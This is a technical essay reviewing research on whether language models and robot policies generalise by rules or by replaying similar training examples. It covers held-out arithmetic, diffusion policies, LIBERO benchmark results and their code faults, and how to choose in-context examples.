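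Pretraining can mislead in the other direction by filling a hole. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on base-9 sums, they saw no clear hole, but the hole came back when they replaced the digits with letters, so that "1+8=10" became "B+I=BA". Llama may have seen base-9 sums in pretraining, or it may have known enough about digits to fill the hole. Either way, the fine-tuning cases alone did not teach it a rule that works for any symbols. A tester should therefore try the model on the left-out region before any fine-tuning, then repeat the experiment with invented names for the products and decisions.

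### Training on explicit rules

If a model relies on nearby cases, more cases of the same kind may not help. Hu and colleagues tried *rule-following fine-tuning* instead. Each training input includes a short program for adding numbers column by column, and the target output quotes each line before carrying it out and records how the variables change.

After training on numbers with up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right. With ordinary written-out steps, it got less than 40% right. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to get more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right. Its remaining errors were mistakes in single operations, such as dropping two digits from a list instead of one.

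Quoting the rule seems to matter more than having it in the input. Removing the program from the input made little difference as long as the model still quoted the relevant line at each step, while removing the quotations hurt performance the most. The researchers tested quoting on longer numbers, not on squares left out of training, so we don't yet know whether it would fix failures on those squares.

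In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the skill carries over to new rules. They first trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to follow rules on 76 tasks, then fine-tuned them on 12 new ones with inputs of length 1 to 5. On inputs of length 6 to 30, these models did better than models fine-tuned only on the new task. This is more encouraging than the earlier result with invented word endings, where practice helped mainly on the kind of question practised. But 8 of the 12 new tasks came from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises that also supplied 66 of the first 76. A shop could try this by having the model quote the relevant clause of its policy, state the number of days, and then decide.

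### Comparing a model with its training text

Retraining a large language model many times is usually too expensive. If its training text is public, a tester can instead fit a rule model and an analogy model to that text and compare the language model with both. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* did this for GPT-J, using English nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always take -ity (availability) and those ending in -ish take -ness (selfishness), but those ending in -ive and -ous vary.

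The rule model infers patterns such as "-ity after -tive" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy model chooses the ending by a vote among the stored words, in which more similar words count more. Each model has one version that counts every distinct word once and another that counts every occurrence. The table shows how often each version agreed with GPT-J on 50 made-up adjectives per class.

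| Adjective class | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Results on the regular classes don't distinguish between the rule and analogy accounts. For the variable classes, the paper describes analogy as a much better match, which somewhat overstates the results. Only the analogy model that counts occurrences beats the rule models, by 4.6 points for -ous and by 2.6 points for -ive, where the difference is not statistically significant. The analogy model that counts distinct words does worse than both rule models on both classes.

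The made-up adjective "pepulative" shows how word frequency matters. The rule model chooses -ity, the suffix that most of the similar words take. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the analogy model that counts occurrences chooses -ness. GPT-J also chooses -ness.

The paper also finds that GPT-J is more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even in classes where a rule would always work, and takes this as evidence against rules for those classes too. I find that less convincing, because a model could memorise the nouns it has seen and still use a rule for new ones. The study is fair evidence that GPT-J generalises by similarity where English is irregular, but weak evidence about tasks with an exact rule.

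### Why other transformers generalise by rule

Chan and colleagues found that small transformers follow a rule when the relevant cases are stored in their weights, which seems to contradict the results on held-out sums and on adjectives. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In Chan and colleagues' task, the rule depended on one of two features, and the model only had to choose the right label. In a sum, every digit matters, and an answer off by one counts as wrong. For adjectives in -ive, there may be no simple rule to find.

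Transformers can also correctly predict a case left out of training when similar cases point to the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray never showed the model the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. If the missing pattern is 111, the correct answer is 1, but the three patterns that differ from it in only one cell all have the answer 0.

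| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

The training patterns nearest to the held-out one all give the wrong answer, and Gray proves that a vote weighted by similarity cannot favour the right answer if its weights never increase with distance. Yet 8 of 80 transformers gave the right answer after 50 passes through the data. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded, even though Gray had chosen patterns on which transformers failed at first.

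The data contained indirect evidence about the missing answer. The model predicted four steps in a row, using its own predictions as inputs, so a wrong answer for 111 caused visible errors in later steps. On a related task, no run succeeded when the model predicted only one step. Gray's result shows that transformers can go beyond similarity, but a model fine-tuned on a shop's file may not, because the file may contain no such evidence about a missing kind of complaint.

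Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a transformer with 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic that included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. It solved all 200 test problems that required adding and then multiplying, though the training set did include a similar sequence, subtracting and then multiplying. The models they trained failed almost completely at adding three-digit numbers when training had used only one- and two-digit numbers, so a rule learned over one range of cases can stop working just outside it.

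Repetition may also make a model rely more on its stored cases. With equal amounts of training text, Lee and colleagues found larger errors on held-out problems when the model trained on 50 problems about 173 times each than when it trained on 1,500 about 7 times each. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 100 passes through the same sums, though the hole in its accuracy on held-out sums was already clear after about four.

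### Finding out which training cases mattered

If a model fails in a region held out of its training data, it needed some of the missing data to answer there. This failure doesn't show which cases the model uses elsewhere. *Training-data attribution* tries to identify those cases by linking an output to particular training examples.

The easiest method is to list the training texts most similar to the new case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with the model's internal vectors and states that the list shows similarity, not influence.

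Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC, a method for estimating the influence of training text. It works backwards through the weight updates from training to estimate how the error on a test problem would change if one block of text were missing. They then removed sets of blocks, retrained the model and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

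Over a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, many of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed that, but the correlation was then only about 0.2. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 training steps in the 152-million-parameter model. A method that needs less compute, which compares gradients at a single saved checkpoint, did about as well as chance.

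Even the accurate scores applied only to one training run. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks had almost no correlation with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). The model may therefore rely on a different past complaint each time the shop trains it.

Patterns across whole kinds of text were more stable. Lee and colleagues removed one kind of arithmetic text at a time from a later part of training and ran each removal with three seeds.

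| Text removed | Held-out problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Solutions with written steps | 0 |
| Separate one-step facts | 126 |
| Program traces | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

Removing the solutions with written steps took away practice with the test's format as well as examples of the arithmetic, because no other texts used that format. Either loss could have contributed to the zero. MAGIC's scores are also hard to interpret. Solutions with written steps and one-step facts were both more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training text, but they were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%.

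The shop can therefore learn more by deleting one kind of complaint at a time than by ranking individual complaints. Suppose removing late toaster complaints makes the model worse on late kettle complaints, but removing the same number of on-time kettle complaints does not. If this holds across several random seeds, lateness probably matters more than the product in whatever measure of similarity the model uses.

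## Testing whether a robot policy replays its demonstrations

The seventh test compares the path a trained robot policy takes with every path in its training data. No two demonstrations of picking up a mug follow exactly the same path, so a robot's actions are easier to trace than a language model's answer of "refund", which doesn't itself show which past complaint it came from, if any.

1. Record one demonstration at each of many mug positions, spread evenly over the table, and leave a region in the middle empty.
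2. Train the policy, then put the mug at the training positions, midway between them and inside the empty region.
3. Measure how close each path the robot takes is to the nearest recorded paths.
4. Build a second policy that explicitly looks up recorded actions, and compare the success rates of the two at the new positions.
5. Move the target or change the instruction, leave the rest of the scene alone, and check whether the robot still reaches for the old place.

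The empty region plays the same part as the squares of sums that Hu and colleagues left out of training.

### How a diffusion policy produces an action chunk

Much of the evidence concerns *diffusion policies*, a common kind of cloned robot policy. A diffusion policy outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy reads the cameras again.

In training, a computer takes a recorded chunk, adds random noise to it, and adjusts a neural network until the network can estimate the noise from the noisy chunk and the camera images. To act, the policy starts with a chunk of pure noise and removes a little at a time. One step is

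x_{k−1} = α(x_k − γ · ε(x_k, k) + z),

where x_k is the chunk with k steps left to go, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and z is a small amount of fresh noise. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the size of z. Because the starting noise is random, the policy can produce different chunks for the same image. This helps when some demonstrators went left around an obstacle and others went right, since the average of the two would hit it.

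For a finite set of demonstrations, the output of a perfectly fitted network has an exact formula. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, build a robot policy from it. Leaving the cameras aside for now, the best estimate of the clean chunk behind a noisy chunk x is

â = Σ w_i · a_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−|x − G·a_i|² / 2σ²).

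Here a_i is a recorded chunk, σ is the remaining noise level, and G is the factor by which the schedule has shrunk the original chunk. This is kernel regression again, with σ as the bandwidth. As σ shrinks, the weight concentrates until one recorded chunk has nearly all of it.

Suppose the data contain only two actions, moving 1 cm right (+1) and moving 1 cm left (−1), and the noisy value is 0.2. With the schedule G = 1 − σ, the estimates are as follows.

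| Noise left (σ) | Weight on +1 | Weight on −1 | Estimated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A network that fit this formula exactly would therefore produce a training action rather than one in between. A diffusion model can produce something new only because its network's fit is inexact. Networks tend to smooth over gaps between training points, and Mishra and Manchester cite research that attributes the novelty of generated images to such errors.

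Robot policies are usually trained under conditions close to those that allow a perfect fit to the training data. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers also usually keep training after the error on held-out data has started to rise. In the paper's experiments, when training stopped at the point where that error was lowest, the policy could not yet accurately reproduce even its own training actions.

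They also trained small diffusion models to draw points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points when trained on 20 of them, and drew the whole star when trained on 100,000. With other shapes, it sometimes filled in the outline where training points were close together but not where the gaps were wide. So even a model that memorises may interpolate where its data are dense.

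### Thirty cups and a held-out square

He and colleagues then tested a diffusion policy on a real robot arm. They trained it to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup at evenly spaced positions around an empty square. The policy received images from a fixed camera and from one on the robot's wrist. Each position had only one demonstration, so the policy never had to choose between two recorded ways of reaching the cup at the same position.

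| Test | Expected if the policy interpolates | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Cup midway between training positions | A path between the recorded ones | Followed one of the surrounding recorded paths |
| Cup moved slowly through the empty square | Intermediate paths, worst in the middle | Stayed close to recorded paths |
| Cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Increasingly poor paths | Stayed close to recorded paths |
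| Unfamiliar objects in the scene, or a picture of a cat or dog as the fixed camera's image | Erratic movement | Followed a recorded path, often the same one or two |

They measured closeness with a similarity score:

S = 1 − (distance from the robot's path to the closest training path) / (distance between the two closest training paths).

Each distance is an average over matched points along the paths. If the robot's path is 0.5 cm from the closest training path, and that training path is 5 cm from the second closest, S is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A robot path halfway between those two training paths is 2.5 cm from each, so S is 0.5. An exact replay gives 1, and a path far from every demonstration can score below zero. At the training positions, the policy's scores were close to 1, and they remained close to 1 when He and colleagues added distracting objects.

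The score doesn't measure whether the robot picked up the cup. He et al. acknowledge this and claim only that the policy recalls its actions, not that the actions work. A high score is also weak evidence of replaying when the cup is near a training position. If training positions are 10 cm apart and the cup is 1 cm from one of them, a policy that adapts perfectly takes a path about 1 cm from the recorded one and scores 0.9. The test is therefore more informative at the midway positions, where adapting scores about 0.5 and replaying scores about 1.

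The score also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the policy replays a recorded grasp but shifts the whole motion to match the cup's new position. The path lies between the recorded ones in table coordinates, so it looks like interpolation, but it is an exact copy in cup coordinates. A tester should calculate the score in both.

The score also doesn't show how the policy chose the path. The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's image, while the cup stayed at a training position. The policy still chose the right recorded path in five of seven altered scenes. The results with these pictures are good evidence that the policy's outputs stay close to its training actions, but much weaker evidence that it finds the most similar training image, since none of those images resembles a cat.

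### Comparing with policies that really do look up actions

If a diffusion policy is effectively a lookup table, an explicit lookup policy should succeed and fail in the same situations. Robotics researchers had already built such policies, including VINN (Pari et al., 2021), which chooses actions by kernel regression over the stored camera images most similar to the current one.

He and colleagues built the *Action Lookup Table*, which copies a single neighbour instead of averaging several. They trained its image encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same frame and different vectors to different frames. At run time, the table finds the stored frame most similar to the current one and plays the recorded movements that followed it. It took about 0.009 seconds to choose an action and needed 45.5 MB of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy.

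The table also flags an input as out-of-distribution when the highest similarity is below a threshold, and the robot then does something safe instead. With a threshold of 0.75 and images alone as input, it flagged two of the seven altered scenes and chose the right path in the other five. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged all seven, so a team has to decide how many unnecessary stops it will accept.

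Both the Action Lookup Table and the diffusion policy grasped the cup every time in the reported real-robot trials, which placed the cup at training positions. Replaying the right demonstration ought to work at those positions, so equal success there is weak evidence that the two policies work alike. Even at those positions, a simpler lookup that compared images pixel by pixel found the right demonstration every time but completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

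Mishra and Manchester provide a harder comparison with their *closed-form diffusion policy*, published in June 2026. It has no neural network and needs no training, because it calculates each denoising step directly from the stored demonstrations. To take account of what the robot observes, it extends the exponent in the formula above to

−|x − G·a_i|² / 2σ² − |z − z_i|² / 2h²,

where z now describes the current observation and z_i the observation stored with action a_i. The bandwidth h controls how far the policy generalises over observations.

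A second bandwidth, τ, controls generalisation over actions. The policy repeats each calculation with random shifts of size τ added to the noisy chunk and averages the results, which blends neighbouring actions. The formula implies that with τ at zero the policy returns a recorded chunk however large h is. Increasing h only lets that chunk come from a less similar situation. A robot policy can therefore score high on generalisation over situations and low on generalisation over actions, or the reverse.

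Mishra and Manchester compared their policy with a nearest-neighbour policy that used the same distance measure, and with published results for a neural diffusion policy built on a transformer. Each task had 200 demonstrations, and the policies received object positions instead of images. The first row of the table gives the share of the target area that the block covered, and the other rows give success rates.

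| Simulated task | Nearest neighbour | Closed-form diffusion | Neural diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 63% | 80% | 79% |
| Move a can | 2% | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 14% | 80% | 89% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 1% | 59% | 84% |
| Hang up a tool | 7% | 20% | 87% |

If the neural policy simply replayed the chunk from the closest observation under this distance measure, it would do about as badly as the nearest-neighbour policy. It did far better on four of the five tasks, which is strong evidence against this kind of replay. The neural policy could still be replaying chunks using a better distance measure. Mishra and Manchester think their own policy is limited mainly by how it measures the distance between observations, and a neural network learns its own measure.

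The closed-form policy's lead over the nearest-neighbour policy is harder to attribute to similarity, because both use the same distances. Blending actions probably helps, and randomness may too, since a policy that always copies the same chunk in the same place can get stuck in a loop. Looping was the closed-form policy's most common failure, especially where demonstrations were sparse. The neural policy also looped, and on the block-pushing task both had trouble when the block was in the top left of the screen. Mishra and Manchester suggest using the closed-form policy to find gaps in the demonstrations before spending hours on training.

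The method also lets an engineer edit a trained policy without retraining it. A neural policy trained only on demonstrations with the block on the left half of the screen scored 36% over the whole task, and a closed-form policy with only the right-hand demonstrations scored 33%. Adding the right-hand demonstrations to the neural policy's calculation at run time raised its score to 58%.

### Large models in familiar and altered scenes

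A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually start with a model with billions of parameters trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. One might expect such a model to rely less on replay than a policy trained on only thirty cups.

The standard test for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket, with 50 demonstrations of each. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. But the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, so a model that replays its demonstrations can do very well.

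In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes and instructions. When they swapped the salad dressing for a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup even though the instruction asked for the dressing. When they removed the dressing, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still fetched the dressing. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed when one instruction asked for both.

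These examples are better evidence of replay than low scores are, because they show where the robot went. The scores follow the same pattern. The models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 averaged 90% to 96% with restyled objects or reworded instructions. When objects changed places or the task changed, OpenVLA and π0 averaged zero and π0.5 averaged 11%. LIBERO-PRO's overall score combines these conditions, so OpenVLA gets 52% even though it completed no episodes with moved objects or a new task.

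*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows two of the models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA).

| Change to the scene | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
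| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

The two largest drops are not the best evidence of replay. A policy that locates the bottle in the image and plans a new path to it will also miss if somebody moves the camera and the policy misjudges the bottle's position. Changing the starting pose is a little more informative, because a replayed movement that starts in a different place also ends in a different place. But a policy that had learned to reach from only one pose would fail too.

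Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into two kinds and found that adding extra objects hardly affected five of the models, while moving the target lowered success much more. They take the first result as a sign that the models attend to the right object, but a model that replays a path would also be unaffected by extra objects. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the normal one. When the instruction and goal were switched to a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task.

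*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why models learn to ignore instructions. Every demonstration pairs many images and movements with a single instruction. If the scene already indicates the task, a model can reduce its training error by predicting movements from the images alone.

### Faults in LIBERO-PRO

Some of the near-zero scores may be due more to the benchmark than to the models. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's standard code takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy run this way is still told to fetch the soup when the simulator counts only fetching the sauce as a success, so a policy that follows the instruction gets the same zero as one that replays a path.

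Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores this affects. They cite an independent re-run in which π0.5's success on new tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the correct instruction. The re-run was reported in a discussion thread about the code, so the exact figure needs confirmation. In the same thread, π0.5 scored 27% on swapped positions, compared with 21% on the leaderboard, so its difficulty with moved objects seems real.

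LIBERO-PRO also includes scenes in which only the target has moved, by 7 to 35 cm. Some of these scenes are impossible to complete. With a 35 cm shift along one axis, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. With the same shift along the other axis, the basket is off the table in four. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 and their own model, RageVLA, on these scenes, with 200 episodes per distance. Every episode in the table below was possible to complete.

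| Distance moved along the first axis | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |

π0.5's gradual decline doesn't fit pure replay of the demonstrations for each task. A gripper that repeats its old path should miss a bottle that is 14 cm away, but π0.5 picked it up more than half the time. It may have adapted its movement, or it may have used a path that it had learned for a different object in roughly that place. Success rates can't separate these explanations, but the similarity score could, if the tester compared each path with the demonstrations for every task.

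### Models from 2026

RageVLA is the clearest attempt to train a policy not to replay its demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal cut human demonstrations into segments, such as the approach and the grasp, and defined each segment relative to the object it acts on. They then moved and turned the objects at random, adjusted the segments to match, and trained the policy on the 132,610 resulting demonstrations that succeeded in simulation. The policy has 0.21 billion parameters and receives images along with a list of the objects and their positions.

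To check whether RageVLA uses that list, they gave each object another object's position and left the images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even in LIBERO's original layouts, where replaying a fixed path should work. They conclude that the policy computes its actions instead of recalling them. The result partly supports this, because a policy that repeats one path per task would not have failed. But a policy that looked up the demonstration with the most similar object positions would also fail if given the wrong positions. The training data consist of recorded motions that are shifted along with the object, so RageVLA could well be replaying motions relative to the object, which would also explain why it can handle displaced targets.

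Xu and colleagues kept the demonstrations but changed the order of training. They first trained the movement-producing part of the model on images alone, then added the instructions. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no demonstrations. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when it completed a task. The table compares these models on LIBERO-PRO.

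| Model | Learned from | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, leaderboard | Demonstrations | 21% | 1% |
| π0.5, independent re-run | Demonstrations | 27% | 26% |
| APT, best version | Demonstrations, first without instructions | 27% | 28% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | Rearranged demonstrations | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Trial and error | Not compared here | 57% |

The rows come from different teams, who may not all have given their models the same instructions. Tang and colleagues compare their 57.4% with the leaderboard's 0.75% for π0.5. If the re-run is right, the real gap is about half as large, but still substantial. Their model has no human demonstrations to replay, although it could repeat movements that earned a reward in training. It was less reliable on familiar tasks, where it succeeded 74.4% of the time.

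Scores on LIBERO-Plus have also improved. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a fixed 15% of its tasks. FastWAM, a recent policy that learns to generate future video alongside its actions, scored 97.0% on LIBERO but 55.3% on LIBERO-Plus. When Yu and colleagues trained the same network on the same demonstrations to predict a compressed description of future images instead of video, its LIBERO-Plus score rose to 64.5%. Their best policy, built on a different pretrained model, scored 81.1%.

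### Whether replay is confined to small datasets

He and colleagues tested only small datasets and say they don't know whether their findings hold for larger ones. The LIBERO results suggest that the variety of data within each task matters more than the total amount. OpenVLA and π0 have billions of parameters and extensive earlier training, but they learned each task from 50 demonstrations in nearly the same layout, so the data for each task were as narrow as a small dataset. After this training, both models behaved much like the cup-grasping policy.

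Training on more varied demonstrations helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes. Its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with altered starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Singh and Kanjilal did not test RageVLA's rearranged demonstrations and its list of object positions separately, so it is not yet known how much each contributed to the improvement. Making the part that produces actions about three times larger raised RageVLA's overall score by only one point. FastWAM improved without any change to its demonstrations, which shows that the training objective matters too.

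A team with 200 demonstrations of picking up a mug should check where the mug stood in them. If it was always within a few centimetres of the same spot, the policy can match the demonstrations by learning only the path to that spot, however large the model it started from. The team can test for this by moving the mug 15 cm and recording the gripper's path. If the gripper closes where the mug used to be, the policy is replaying its demonstrations. If it reaches the mug but knocks it over, the path has adapted and the problem is in the grasp, so the team needs different demonstrations.

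## Choosing which examples to show

If a system follows its examples, the choice of examples determines much of what it does. The shop's file may hold 10,000 complaints while the prompt has room for only twenty, so a retriever selects which ones to include. Changing how it selects them can change the model's decisions without retraining.

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Jiachang Liu et al., 2021) retrieved the examples nearest to each query. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that this helped, and that later retrievers that learned from the language model's own scores helped more. A retriever's designer must decide how to measure similarity, how many examples to show, how to order them, how varied they should be, and whether to rank them by similarity or by how much they help.

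### Similarity measure and number of examples

A good similarity measure compares whatever determines the right action. In one task from *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (Van der Merwe and Jha, 2025), a robot repeatedly strikes a puck of unknown size and friction towards a target. Before each new attempt, GPT-4o receives 20 stored corrections and proposes a change to the last strike. Two pucks that stop short both need a harder strike, even if their friction differs, so the retriever selects stored attempts with a similar strike and a similar miss. On three of four simulated tasks, GPT-4o did worse when it received the final position and the target separately instead of the difference between them, although the numbers contain the same information. By the same reasoning, the shop should compare complaints by the applicable policy clause and the days since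 purchase more than by their wording.

More examples often help, but the improvement may come from a few of them. To test this, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, measured Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on reasoning tasks with many random subsets of the examples. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from which examples are present, and ranked each example by how much adding it raised the predicted accuracy. On a task about geometric shapes, the top 10 examples worked at least as well as the bottom 30. On a task about ambiguous sentences, fewer than 20 of the top examples did almost as well as all 42. On the other tasks, accuracy peaked early and then fell as they added lower-ranked examples.

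They then built a method, BRIDGE, that alternates between selecting examples and rewriting them. The model uses the selected examples to write new reasoning for all the training questions, and the correct answers, with their reasoning, become the pool for the next round of selection. The table gives average accuracy on 16 tasks.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75, with reasoning the model wrote | 74.1% |
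| Only those the model had answered correctly | 79.6% |
| A selected subset of the correct ones | 82.1% |
| All rewritten, with that subset as a guide | 84.6% |
| After a second round of selecting and rewriting | 87.1% |

Selection alone raised the score with the correct examples by 2.5 points. Rewriting twice without selection reached 82.4%, so a few strong examples explain only part of the improvement. The shop's cases contain decisions but no reasoning, so the shop could select among them but would have no reasoning to rewrite. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring weak examples.

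### Order and variety

Van der Merwe and Jha order their 20 examples from least to most similar, so the closest one comes just before the query. They followed earlier work and did not test other orders. This order is a sensible default if the closest case should count most, but a wrong decision in that case may do more damage. In Liu's experiments with repeated labels, a single example placed last could undo the effect of all the others. The shop can check for this effect by running the same examples in reverse order.

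Similarity search can also fill the prompt with near-duplicates. Gao and Gao's findings on attention and repeated labels are a reason to limit these but still include at least two refunds and two replacements. The evidence that variety alone helps is weak. When Li and colleagues limited how much of a robot policy's context a single demonstration could fill, the policy's success rate stayed at 72.5%.

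### Robot policies that take demonstrations as input

An ordinary cloned policy stores its demonstrations in its weights, so nobody can choose new ones when it runs. Some newer policies take demonstrations as input instead. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the order.

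REGENT, by Sridhar and others (2025), is a policy trained on queries interleaved with their nearest neighbours from the demonstrations. It learns how to act given similar cases, and it can work in a new environment by retrieving from demonstrations recorded there. Its baseline, Retrieve and Play, uses the nearest-neighbour rule without a trained policy. It finds the stored camera frame most similar to the current one and executes the action recorded with it. Comparing the two shows how much the trained policy improves on copying alone.

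RICL, also by Sridhar and others, adds retrieval to an existing vision-language-action model. Engineers fine-tune the model on inputs where the current frame follows the most similar demonstration frames, each paired with its action. They can then teach it a new task without further training by adding demonstrations of that task to the pool it searches.

Li and colleagues tested a version of RICL that another developer had adapted to LIBERO. It retrieves four frames before every action. When they swapped each task's demonstrations for those of a different task, its success rate fell from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks from its further training, and from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight tasks outside that training. This policy depends on its demonstrations, so the choice among them could matter a great deal.

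### Measuring which demonstrations help

Li and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the 20 demonstrations for each task, by similarity and by *utility*, which they measured from the robot's successes.

1. Draw 60 random pools of five demonstrations.
2. Run the policy from ten starting states with each pool and record the success rate.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the success rate from which demonstrations are in the pool.
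4. Take the five demonstrations with the highest coefficients and test them from 40 other starting states.

The scores are

φ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X has a row for each pool and a column for each demonstration, with a 1 if the pool contains it and a 0 if not. The vector y holds the success rates. Both have their averages subtracted, and λ, set to 1, pulls the scores towards zero to limit the effect of noise. If pools with demonstration 7 succeed 62% of the time and pools without it 54%, demonstration 7 gets a positive score, unless other demonstrations in the same pools account for the difference. The scores are relative, because adding a demonstration to a pool of five means leaving out another.

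Like the retriever, the similarity ranking used the distance between image vectors from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. For each test scene, it picked the five demonstrations whose frames came closest to the robot's first view.

| Pool of five demonstrations | First 7 tasks | 12 further tasks | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 77.5% | 60.0% | 66.4% |
| Most similar | 65.7% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
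| Random | 67.5% | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Lowest utility | 54.6% | 37.5% | 43.8% |

Ranking by utility beat ranking by similarity by 10.8 points (95% interval 5.4 to 16.2) and did better on 15 of the 19 tasks. Ranking by similarity did no better than drawing at random. The policy still used similarity to pick frames from every pool, so the experiment doesn't show that similarity is useless for choosing which moment of a demonstration to show.

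The advantage was smaller with larger pools. It was 12.9 points with three demonstrations and 11.8 with five on the first seven tasks, but only 0.7 with ten, when the best and worst halves of the file both contain many middling demonstrations. A well-chosen five also beat the standard pool of all 20 by 7.0 points over two runs. Keeping all 20 but retrieving by utility gave a lead of 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

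Measuring utility took 600 runs per task, or about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. A shorter search of 100 runs tried ten random pools ten times each and kept the best one. It reached 73.8% on the first seven tasks, closing about two thirds of the gap between choosing by similarity and the full method. On a physical robot, even 100 runs would take much longer than a similarity search. Dropping the five worst demonstrations and drawing at random from the rest did not clearly help.

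The scores for individual demonstrations are very noisy. Each demonstration appears in only about 15 of the 60 pools, and when Li and colleagues scored the demonstrations separately on each half of the starting states, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.14. The ranking is good enough to pick a better pool on average, but a single demonstration's score is too unreliable to justify deleting it.

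The result also comes from one simulated policy. Three other versions of it did no better with demonstrations of the right task than with demonstrations of another task, so there was no reason to select among demonstrations for them. The policy nearly always failed at most of the tasks that Li and colleagues screened for the second group, and they kept only those where it succeeded 25% to 85% of the time. Choosing better demonstrations may help little when a policy nearly always fails.

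### Why a close match can be a bad guide

Choosing demonstrations by image similarity can fail when two tasks share a scene, because a picture of the starting scene doesn't show what the robot has to do there. Li and colleagues mixed the demonstrations of pairs of tasks and checked which five the similarity ranking picked. When the scenes differed, all five always came from the right task. When the tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half came from the wrong task. For one of these tasks, the closest demonstration showed the wrong goal in 57.5% of scenes.

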